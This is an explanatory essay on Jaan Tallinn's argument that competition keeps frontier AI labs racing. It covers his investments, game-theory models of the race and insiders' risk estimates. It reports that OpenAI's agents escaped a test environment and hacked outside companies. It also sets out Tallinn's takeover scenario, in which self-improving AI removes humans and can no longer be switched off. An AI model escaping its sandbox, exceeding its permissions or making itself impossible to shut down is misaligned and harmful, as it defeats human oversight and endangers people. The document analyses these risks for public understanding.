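# Jaan Tallinn's warnings about the race between frontier AI labs

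## Who Jaan Tallinn is and what danger he sees in the race

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor. He was a founding engineer of the internet-calling service Skype and an early backer of two leading AI companies, DeepMind and Anthropic. Since about 2009 he has spent much of his time and money on the risk that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Today he warns mostly about the companies, arguing that competition drives them to build more capable systems faster than anyone can make those systems safe. He also says that people inside the companies admit the danger, and that only a limit binding every company at once can end the race.

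A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. A training run is the long, costly computation that produces a new model. Tallinn worries much less about the use of finished models than about training. He explained why in May 2024 on Manifold, the podcast of the physicist Steve Hsu. When people work out where to use finished AI systems, he said, society can draw on its long experience of regulating technology. During training, by his account, megawatts of electricity and terabytes of data go into a black box for months, and nobody can guarantee what happens in there. He called such experiments at the frontier "completely reckless".

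Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build more capable AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. Self-sustaining AI is Tallinn's own term for AI that can maintain and improve itself and its infrastructure without humans. An AI could do either without the other, and part of his argument depends on how easily the first leads to the second.

### From Skype to the AI companies

Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia, ran a computer games company for ten years and worked on the file-sharing program Kazaa before Skype. In 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype and looking for something to do next, he came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who argued that machines smarter than people could be fatal to them. The roughly thousand essays were mixed in with another author's posts on a shared blog, so Tallinn wrote software to put them in order. He still couldn't keep up,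 he told Manifold in late April 2026, and eventually emailed Yudkowsky out of the blue. They met in 2009, and Tallinn came away convinced that this would be the most important topic in the world.

He went on to co-found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, which studies threats to human survival, and a couple of years later the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in frontier AI development. He was also investing in AI during this time, and bought into DeepMind before Google acquired it. In early 2021, Dario Amodei approached Tallinn and others to raise money for a new company called Anthropic, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026), which retells a Forbes article. Tallinn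 led the first funding round.

His idea of the danger changed over those years. In 2018, one of the disasters he described was still a laboratory accident in which researchers experiment with a system that learns how to learn, it begins to improve itself, and they find they can no longer turn it off. The remedy for such an accident is mainly technical. Someone has to solve what researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI aims that fit with human ones.

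A year later, in Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*, he talked at length about alignment but also about how particular companies behaved. He vouched for the safety staff at OpenAI and DeepMind. He thought OpenAI was better placed to listen to its safety staff because it had cared about safety from the start, whereas DeepMind had "tacked" the capability on later. Google Brain, then a separate Google lab, had no safety researchers and, from what he heard, a culture that discouraged even discussing safety. He thought the underlying problem was that the world offered no incentive to work on alignment.

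In the same interview he took up an idea of Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer. Drexler thought that people and their AI tools already form a single system that improves AI, and that the tools can take over more of the work. He therefore thought it a mistake to imagine one period in which people improve AI and a later one in which AI improves itself. The interview contains most of Tallinn's present argument, but he did not yet stress competition between companies as the driving force. He had added that point by April 2021. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he said that companies adopt AI for the same reason they hire employees, to get more done before their competitors do. If that pressure goes far enough, some organisations may end up with no humans in the loop.

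### How a race could leave people out

In April 2026, Tallinn told Manifold that the leading labs are in a "cutthroat race". Until very recently, he said, a lab with a capable system had to release it as fast as possible, because releases brought in revenue and investment. He named Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as an exception. A lab under this pressure has a strong reason to use its AI for its own work, and Tallinn reported explicit demand for this inside the companies.

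The clearest example of AI helping to build AI is code. Training a new model takes a lot of ordinary software engineering, and coding agents from the last generation can now do much of it. Tallinn had also heard that chip designers increasingly use AI, so AI helps to make the chips that later AI will run on. He expects that this loop could eventually become much tighter, with a system in a data centre improving itself directly, without new chips or factories.

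He compared this to an epidemic, where more virus means more infections and more infections mean more virus. A process that feeds back into its own speed, he said, grows exponentially. That is true if the rate of progress is proportional to the AI capability already reached, C, so that dC/dt = kC. If each gain in capability speeds up further work by less than that, as in dC/dt = kCᵖ with p between 0 and 1, progress still accelerates, but C grows only as a power of time. Slow steps that AI can't hurry, like building a chip factory or waiting for an experiment to finish, lower p, so the feedback Tallinn describes can be real without producing exponential growth.

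In 2021 Tallinn said that the people he knew who were training large models saw no diminishing returns to computing power. This worried him, because diminishing returns would have meant there was still time. In 2026 he still saw no sign of progress stopping. These observations are some evidence that more computing power keeps producing better models, but the value of p depends on how much AI speeds up the next round of research, which they don't measure.

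Tallinn finds a self-improving AI hard to picture, so he suggests picturing a self-improving AI company instead. The company automates one process after another, lets staff go as they start to slow the work down, and finally replaces the chief executive. It then has no humans left but goes on developing AI as before. Nobody has to plan this outcome, because each replacement makes sense by itself to a firm whose rivals are doing the same.

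This is a good picture that makes the mechanism easy to see, but it leaves out two things. First, a chief executive answers to a board and shareholders, who can profit from an automated company without giving up the power to close it. Competition explains why they would want fewer employees, but it explains less well why they would give up control, unless events were moving too fast for them to follow. Tallinn thinks that would happen, and in 2021 he gave the example of automated trading, which was already too fast for people to track. Second, a company with no staff would still buy electricity, chips and repairs from businesses with many employees, so it would be self-improving but not yet self-sustaining.

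Tallinn answers that the same pressure works on the whole economy. In his scenario, robots build data centres once humans become the bottleneck. Human police and soldiers enforce the law today, but machines come to guard the machines' infrastructure, and people may no longer be able to resist its spread. Data centres compete with farms for land and the farms lose, because an economy that serves AI has little use for food. He also sees a feedback loop in which the economy caters less to people as more of them lose their jobs, and replacing the remaining workers becomes more profitable. A sufficiently capable AI might not need an economy at all, he argued, pointing out that grass grows without one and that humans don't trade with ants.

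He makes the same argument against the common objection that people can always pull the plug. They can today, because AI can't yet build and maintain its own infrastructure. He thinks this safety depends on a limitation that the labs are spending heavily to remove. Something that sustains itself is much harder to switch off, and he compared this to Covid: "We kind of pulled the plug on COVID but like not really."

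Tallinn opened the interview by saying that nobody knows how the future will unfold. He called the story of the economy turning towards AI "probably not very likely", because it has so many steps, but offered it because it is easy to understand. He is more confident in the general claim that economic pressure favours AI that doesn't need people, and will keep doing so unless somebody pushes back. On timing, he would say only that it is probably a matter of years, not decades. He prefers not to give a probability of catastrophe, for fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy. He did offer a guess, which can't be derived from his argument, that humanity would be "80% doomed or something" in a hypothetical world where he gave up this work and spent his time dancing.

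He supports the claim about speed by comparing spending. By his rough estimate, the world puts about $1 trillion a year into AI infrastructure, including energy, and less than $1 billion into safety research, a ratio of more than 1,000 to 1. He gave both figures in conversation, and added that the smaller one depends on what counts as "safety". The larger one includes data centres that serve customers as well as those that train new models. Even a tenfold error would leave a ratio of more than 100 to 1. Tallinn himself raised a more serious problem in 2024, when he called safety research a "double-edged sword" because researchers who understand a model better can also make it more capable. If so, moving money from infrastructure to safety research would slow the race less than the ratio suggests, which helps to explain why he now talks less about funding research and more about rules.

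### The objection that he paid for the race

Tallinn helped finance two of the companies he warns about, and one of them has made him extremely rich. The Wall Street Journal profiled him in September 2026. The headline of Деловые ведомости's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026), an Estonian report on the profile, sums up the complaint that he earns billions from a technology he fears.

He has been answering this complaint for years. In the 2021 Future of Life Institute interview, he said critics wrongly assume the companies would go without the money if he didn't invest, when someone else would provide it. He can change whose money it is. Venture capital funds invest on behalf of others, such as pension funds, and are legally obliged to seek the highest return, but a wealthy individual investing his own money is free to lose it. If an AI company's founders want to turn down a profitable military contract,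 for example, an owner like Tallinn can let the profit go. He also liked the access. He joked that he invested in AI companies so he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about the dangers of AI, then said he had literally done so.

By 2024 he had narrowed his reasons for investing to having a voice in the company and displacing investors who don't care. He told Manifold that he is "always like a small investor" because he tries not to speed the company up.

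That last remark is hard to reconcile with his investment in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, and a lead investor normally negotiates the terms and puts in a large share of the money. His stake may well look small next to the billions that came later, but a company needs money most at the start. The displacement argument also fits poorly with his own account of the race. In 2026 he said that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had once hoped to build a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety, and that this plan stopped working once OpenAI, and then Anthropic and xAI, came along. If extra competitors made the race harder to stop, whether Anthropic got started matters more than who owned its shares. Tallinn assumes Amodei would have found the money elsewhere, and he may be right, but nobody can check.

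Tallinn has turned out to have little influence at Anthropic. He turned down a seat on its board because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. That was scrupulous, but it meant giving up the most direct formal influence available to him. In April 2026 Hsu asked him whether he had played a part in the decision to hold back Mythos. He said he hadn't directly. The board had grown, he said, each stakeholder had less and less of a say, and things now moved too fast to follow for someone who didn't live nearby. He doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. Since Anthropic's $81 billion flotation in November 2026, his investment also does little to displace other investors. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists Amazon and Google among the big winners, and anyone with a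 brokerage account can now buy shares.

Tallinn's wealth has grown enormously. In September 2026, on Äripäev's radio programme *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal*, the compilers of Estonia's rich list valued his assets at more than €10 billion, with Anthropic making up the largest part. Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) estimated his total wealth, including assets other than his Anthropic shares, at €15.5 billion on the day of Anthropic's flotation.

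Tallinn's stake in Anthropic plainly gives him a conflict of interest, but on the main question that interest runs against what he says. He was warning about AI more than a decade before Anthropic existed, so the stake can't explain the warning. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reported that within weeks of the flotation he was telling the BBC that the training of new models "needs to stop", which investors who price a company for growth would hardly welcome. A halt could serve his interests by freezing Anthropic's rivals too while the company went on selling its existing models, but that seems a strange way to protect a fortune. Tallinn also said in 2018, half joking, that he saw little point in piling up money, because the human economy might well not survive the arrival of human-level AI.

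His financial interest matters more when he compares the labs. In the April interview he cited Anthropic's restraint over Mythos as a hopeful sign and described the company as probably more consensus-based than the others. He said OpenAI was "probably like mostly a Sam show", meaning that its chief executive, Sam Altman, ran it alone, but added that he had little view into the company. These judgements may be fair, but he has most of his wealth in one of the competitors, which is a reason to discount his comparisons but not his argument about the race.

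## Why a single lab cannot leave the race

In the April 2026 Manifold interview, Tallinn was asked why the heads of the labs push ahead with a technology they admit is dangerous. He answered that it is "not really possible to slow down the race unilaterally". If one lab slows or stops while its rivals carry on, it only takes itself out of the race.

Tallinn reasons that competition for revenue and investment rewards the lab that releases its best model first. People and ideas also move between labs, so the leaders stay fairly close together. If one lab slows down, several others are close enough to take its place, and one of them trains the model it declined to train.

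Tallinn thinks of the world as a game with four players: the AI companies, the US government, the Chinese government and everybody else. He said that, until very recently, the pressure to release left the companies without "much free will".

Critics of the industry accept much of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues against letting AI companies regulate themselves, and he too describes a few firms racing for market share and investors' money. But "free will" overstates the point. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, but even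 this implies that the company has some room to choose.

In 2022, Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei calls this "very commercially expensive" and says he was worried about setting off an arms race. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and the race began anyway, as one would expect from Tallinn's argument. But Anthropic stayed in the race, and by September 2026 Karpf was describing it as the company that was winning. A six-month delay may have hurt a lab less in 2022 than it would now, but the episode shows that a lab can pause and come back.

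### Hassabis's plan to build a lead and spend it

Hassabis's old plan for DeepMind was to get well ahead and then "spend down the lead" on safety, which would have let it pause without falling behind. A lab two years ahead can stop for nearly two years and still be in front when it starts again, but a two-month lead is unlikely to allow enough time for a hard research problem.

Tallinn says the plan failed because researchers and ideas moved between companies, which let the newer labs catch up. Amodei himself left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic.

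The plan had another weakness, which Tallinn didn't mention. A lab has to go fast to build a lead, and its rivals then go faster to catch up. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for this, saying that its own race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) induces others to race as well.

Amodei has a different use for a lead, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, the movement of talent that keeps rivals close also spreads good practices. However, a rival that copied a halt in training, unlike one that copied a testing procedure, would fall behind unless the others halted too.

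### An example with two labs

An invented example, which isn't Tallinn's, helps to show when a lab would want to leave alone. Two labs each choose whether to race or stop:

- If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 20% and each lab's prize is 5.
- If only one races, the risk is 15%. The racer's prize is 10 and the other lab gets nothing.
- If both stop, the risk is 2% and each lab's prize is 4, from selling the models it already has.

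The labs collect their prizes only if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe costs each of them L, in the same units as the prizes. These are the expected payoffs for one lab:

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab races** | 0.80 × 5 − 0.20L = 4 − 0.20L | 0.85 × 10 − 0.15L = 8.5 − 0.15L |
| **Lab stops** | −0.15L | 0.98 × 4 − 0.02L = 3.92 − 0.02L |

If its rival races, a lab does better by racing than by stopping as long as 4 is more than 0.05L, which means L is below 80. If the rival stops, the lab still does better by racing as long as 4.58 is more than 0.13L, which means L is below about 35.

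Suppose L is 20. Each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each has an expected payoff of 0. Both would do better if they both stopped, with an expected payoff of 3.52 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The same holds for any L between about 0.4 and 35. Below that range, the labs lose so little in a catastrophe that they would rather both race than both stop.

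When L is 50, a lab whose rival has stopped expects a payoff of 2.92 from stopping and 1 from racing, so it stops too. If the rival races, the lab expects −6 from racing and −7.5 from stopping, so it races. For L between about 35 and 80, the race is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which both labs would rather stop together but each will stop only if it expects the other to.

Once L passes 80, a lab does better by stopping even if its rival continues. When L is 100, a lab that stops alone has an expected payoff of −15, which is very bad but better than the −16 it would get by racing.

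The upper limit depends on how much the risk falls when one lab leaves. In the example, it falls by five points, from 20% to 15%. Suppose there are many close rivals, so that one exit lowers the risk by only one point, with the other numbers unchanged. Racing is then the better choice for a lab as long as 4 is more than 0.01L, so the upper limit rises from 80 to 400. The lower limit stays at about 35, because it depends on what a lab would do after everyone else had stopped. Having close rivals, which Tallinn stresses, therefore greatly widens the range in which all the labs would stop together but none would stop alone.

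### The objection that this is no arms race

The usual view is that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, as in the Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Katja Grace, a researcher who writes for AI Impacts, thinks this view confuses what people are doing with what is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) points out that a room full of people playing chess isn't a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. In the same way, companies can race to build AI when going fast is a mistake even by selfish standards. She compares them to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

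*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, models a similar point. Let W be the gain from winning, D the harm from losing control of the AI, and q the probability that the winner loses control. The loser of the race loses as much as the winner gains, and if both sides build, each is equally likely to win. If the rival holds off, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD and holding off is worth 0, so holding off is better when q exceeds W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. Above it, the race is a stag hunt, and each side would keep an agreement not to build if it were sure the other would too.

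This is a good argument against people who say that an agreement is hopeless because everyone would break it. It is much weaker against Tallinn, who claims only that a lab can't end the race by itself, which is still true in a stag hunt. In the post's model, a side whose rival is building always does better by building too, unless doom is certain. The model assumes that one builder is as dangerous as two, so dropping out alone doesn't reduce the danger. Grace worries that people use the race to justify speed or to give up on coordination, but Tallinn does neither.

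Her objection is stronger when the possible loss is very large, and Tallinn believes human extinction is at stake. When both labs race, each one's prize is 5, so the upper limit of 400 is 80 times the prize. On those numbers, anyone who thinks extinction is more than 80 times as bad as the prize is good should leave, even if leaving lowers the risk by only one point. For a lab leader who shares Tallinn's beliefs, staying in the race then starts to look more like a choice than a necessity.

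Tallinn has two possible replies. One is that a catastrophe could take the money of a company's shareholders and the lives of its staff, but nearly all the victims would be outsiders. The L that a company uses in its decisions may therefore be far smaller than the L for the whole world. Tallinn made a related point when he said that AI, like other industries, needs rules to stop companies imposing "massive" costs on society.

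The other reply is that leaving may not lower the risk. If the lab that leaves is more careful than those that remain, the risk could even go up, and in that case no value of L, however large, makes leaving worthwhile. Every lab has a motive to believe this about itself, and nobody has measured whether it is true. The example also treats the rival's choice as fixed, but a leading lab that stopped publicly might frighten its rivals or a government into acting. Tallinn's argument is weakest here, because he has said that one company's restraint might relieve the pressure on all of them.

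### What the labs and their staff say about the pressure

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis appeared with Amodei and said that AI smarter than humans at nearly everything would leave people in "uncharted territory", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Tallinn often mentions that both men called for some kind of slowdown, and thinks people should listen to them.

Amodei's explanation of why he couldn't slow down differed slightly from Tallinn's. According to the podcast The AI Daily Brief, he asked why they couldn't slow to Hassabis's timeline. When it was suggested that he could just do it, he replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. Tallinn sees the race as happening mostly in the United States. If the main pressure comes from abroad, a deal among American labs would leave much of it in place.

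By September, Amodei was giving more weight to competition between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a "race to the bottom" and argued that coordination would let labs take more time without losing their commercial advantage. Anthropic had made a similar case in June. According to Quartz (2026), it said that a pause by a single lab would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation the situation requires. The company wanted several well-funded labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

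The broadest evidence is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the frontier labs published on 28 July 2026. Mowshowitz gives the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories warn that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

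akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the first day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 the next day and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later gave 1,324. They included Amodei and his co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. An early count that Mowshowitz quotes put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Most employees hadn't signed, but senior researchers had done so in larger proportion.

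The lab employees who signed the statement are best placed to know how strong the pressure is, but they also have reason to stress it, since it helps excuse what their employers are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The statement is therefore good evidence that the labs feel trapped, but weaker evidence that they are. Explaining why he signed, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao made a more modest and more easily defended claim than Tallinn's, that no individual actor is "willing to stop unilaterally".

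### When labs did hold back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. It limited the preview to selected organisations. Tallinn called this the first "serious counterexample" to his view that the companies wouldn't regulate themselves. He hoped that once one company had resisted the incentive to release quickly, the others would feel less pressure.

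The decision is evidence against the claim that a lab must release its best model at once, but it provides little evidence about whether a lab can stop training. Anthropic had already trained Mythos, and a company can use a finished model internally before customers get access, including to help build the next one. In June Anthropic announced a model of the same class, with added safeguards, for general use. Tallinn thinks the main danger lies in training, so restricting a release removes some of the risk of misuse but does not address his larger worry.

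It is also unclear how much of the restraint was Anthropic's own. In December Tallinn told the BBC that he was encouraged by the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026). If he meant Mythos, his best example of a company restraining itself is partly a case of government restraint, which better supports his argument for outside limits.

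OpenAI did pause training that summer, but because of an accident of its own. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced the pause, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described as covering parts of OpenAI's frontier development. About six weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with large gains in science and coding. OpenAI was still in the race, which hadn't visibly slowed. Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic now seemed to be competing to look the most safety-conscious, while taking care not to slow so much that they lost customers to a better model.

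Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is a closer test than the Mythos decision because it slows the work that Tallinn fears. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company put off its next model until January 2027 and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. The delay reportedly applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic took both steps without waiting for its rivals.

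Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", which it may be given how fast the field now moves. But it is about a quarter as long as the 2022 delay, and a lab with even a small lead could absorb it. Anthropic could also afford a delay unusually easily, because it had just raised about $81 billion when it went public. The delay shows that a rich lab at the front can choose to give up some weeks of training. Stopping for a year would put a lab's customers and funding at much greater risk, and no frontier lab has tried it.

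Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, had both responded favourably to Amodei's call in September for a slower pace. In early December it was too soon to tell whether either of them would match Anthropic's six-week delay or use it to catch up.

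## What people inside the labs are said to admit

Tallinn's warning about the race depends on the models being dangerous, and he says the people who build them agree that they are. In a remark that campaigners still quote, he said he hadn't met anyone in the AI labs who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%. He added that the public should know the labs are risking people's lives.

### Where the remark comes from

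ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*, a campaign group's collection of quotations, dates the remark to May 2023. A campaign page, *AI moratorium is necessary to avoid extinction*, has a shorter version and adds in square brackets that the risk is "from a large-scale AI experiment". Neither version names the talk or interview, so it is unclear what question Tallinn was answering. Much of the thinking behind the remark, though not the remark itself, appears in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, his long conversation with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution on 13 April 2023.

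The words in brackets specify the risk from a single training run. Without those words, Tallinn's acquaintances may have meant the risk from AI as a whole, over many years.

The Labenz interview gives some support to the narrower reading. Tallinn estimated the risk of a "life-ending disaster" at 1 to 50% per generation of models, meaning each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. He also thought it would have been unreasonable, before OpenAI trained GPT-4, to put its risk below 1%. So he was thinking about one generation at a time that spring, and 1% was the bottom of his range. The people he had spoken to may have been thinking about something else.

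Even on the narrower reading, Tallinn was only reporting what nobody had told him. His remark is as consistent with a researcher who never gave him a number as with one who said 30%. It isn't a survey, and neither Tallinn nor his acquaintances had measured the risk.

Tallinn's claim about what people inside the labs admit can't cover everyone in the industry. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed the danger, as Tallinn told Labenz. In the same conversation, Tallinn placed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with DeepMind, in the first tier of labs doing the most dangerous experiments, and those are probably the labs he meant.

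### What 1% per run adds up to

If each training run carries a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% after 10 runs, 18% after 20 and 39% after 50, and it passes 50% at the 69th run. The formula for n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the risk of each run given that the earlier ones were safe.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares the labs to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He writes that no sane passenger would agree, and that the labs haven't asked the people they are putting at risk. With a world population of eight billion, a 1% risk of killing everyone amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Häggström is wary of relying on such averages when the probability is tiny, such as one in a million, but 1% is not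 that small.

He also warns against setting a risk limit for each model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development as a whole. If the labs accepted a 2% risk with each release, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

Häggström counts every company's releases, which probably overstates how fast the risk builds. If one lab's model turns out to be safe, a rival's similar model a month later adds little new danger. Tallinn's generations are a better unit because nobody knows in advance what a new one will do. In April 2023 he expected a new generation every 6 to 18 months, which would mean between two and seven by now.

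Tallinn's arithmetic was slightly off. His central estimate of the risk from each generation of AI was 7%, the geometric mean of 1% and 50%, and he told Labenz that after another five or six generations humanity would be "more likely dead than not". At 7% per generation, the cumulative risk is only 30 to 35% after five or six generations and doesn't pass 50% until the tenth. His conclusion requires a risk of about 11 to 13% per generation, which is within his range but well above his central estimate.

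Training has destroyed nothing on that scale since 2023, and how much that should reassure someone depends on their initial estimate of the risk. Ten safe runs are 90% likely if each carries a 1% risk, and 11% likely if each carries a 20% risk. Someone who thought those two risk levels equally probable before the ten runs should now be 89% confident in the lower one. If they were instead choosing between 1% and no risk, also with equal confidence, they should barely change their view, to 47% for 1% and 53% for zero.

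The same test counts against the top of Tallinn's range. If the risk were 50% per generation, the chance of two safe generations would be 25%, and the chance of seven would be less than 1%. His central estimate of 7% is easily compatible with the test, since even seven safe generations would be 60% likely at that risk.

One problem with the calculation is that nobody would be here to count the runs if one had been fatal, though philosophers disagree about how far this weakens the evidence. A more practical problem is that the risk may grow as models get stronger. If it started at 0.1% and doubled with each generation, there would be a 97% chance of getting through the first five generations safely, but the tenth would carry a risk of 51%. A good record with weaker models is little evidence that the stronger ones Tallinn fears will be safe.

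### What the labs now say in public

In 2023 Tallinn complained that lab leaders shared his worries in private but wouldn't act on them in public. He called this a "dissonance" in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, after Anthropic and other labs he had funded declined to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. Chace, in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, reported him saying that the leaders of the main labs, apart from LeCun, had some sympathy with the letter's arguments but didn't say so openly.

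But they had spoken openly about the danger itself. When asked in 2011 how likely human extinction was within about a year of human-level AI, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. On 30 May 2023, the month of Tallinn's remark, Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

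Since then, more people have attached numbers to the danger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the labs in a post of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

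These are some of the statements that ControlAI and Axios have collected:

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | 10–25% that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2025 | 10–20% that killer robots annihilate humanity, in 5 to 10 years |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | Underlying risk "actually pretty high", no number |
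| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | Superintelligence still the greatest threat to mankind's existence, no number |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% that humans go extinct within a decade |

With these on record, and more than a thousand lab employees signed on to July's statement on pacing AI, Tallinn no longer needs to report private conversations to show that people in the labs are worried. But the estimates measure different things. Amodei's 25% covers outcomes short of extinction. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that September, gave a conditional warning instead: if someone builds superintelligence without better alignment, he expects humans to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die".

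None of these numbers is for a single training run. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10% over the next decade and expects 50 frontier training runs in that time. If the risk is spread evenly, each run carries a risk of about 0.2%, well below Tallinn's 1%. If the researcher expects only ten big steps, the risk is about 1% each. An insider can therefore be very worried about AI and still think the next run is very unlikely to cause extinction.

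The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in August 2024 that the companies saw "maybe a 5 or 10% chance" of losing control at some point and facing extinction. His figure, too, is for AI as a whole. The public record thus strongly supports a broad version of Tallinn's claim, that many senior people in the labs put the total risk far above 1%, but offers much less support for the version that includes the bracketed words.

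OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 may be the nearest thing to an official admission about one particular model. It concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and called for more research. Häggström likens this to a report by Manhattan Project physicists on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, and also recommended further work. However, OpenAI's report gave no probability of a catastrophe, and it dealt with the finished model rather than the training run.

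### How far to trust the testimony

AI Impacts, a research group, says in a draft page that people who build AI are worth listening to because they know the technology well and often see new systems before anyone else. It cautions that quotations may be out of date or lack context, and that surveys are more representative of the field.

The lab researchers Tallinn met were not a random sample. According to Semafor, he got to know many leading figures, including Amodei, through Yudkowsky's research institute, which exists because of this danger. He told Labenz that he had spent time at Anthropic and DeepMind but only a little at OpenAI. Researchers who found the subject silly had little reason to seek him out. Selection also works in the other direction, because people who find the risk intolerable may leave a lab, as Coxon did, or never join one.

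The worry extends well beyond the people Tallinn knows. In an older survey by AI Impacts, nearly half the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Aza Raskin, a technology critic, cited the survey in a television interview summarised in *Video Link*, and compared it to boarding a plane when half its engineers see a 10% chance of a fatal crash. The comparison makes the researchers' estimates seem better founded than they are, because aircraft engineers can draw on a long record of flights and crashes, while AI researchers are guessing about something that has never happened. The survey also asked about AI's eventual effects, so it doesn't measure the risk from the next training run.

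Many people suspect that the labs talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Axios reported that some people called Hubinger's post a blunder and others called it calculated "fear marketing" before Anthropic's flotation. Critics of the 2023 statement had similarly suspected that it was public relations or an attempt to shape regulation in the signatories' favour.

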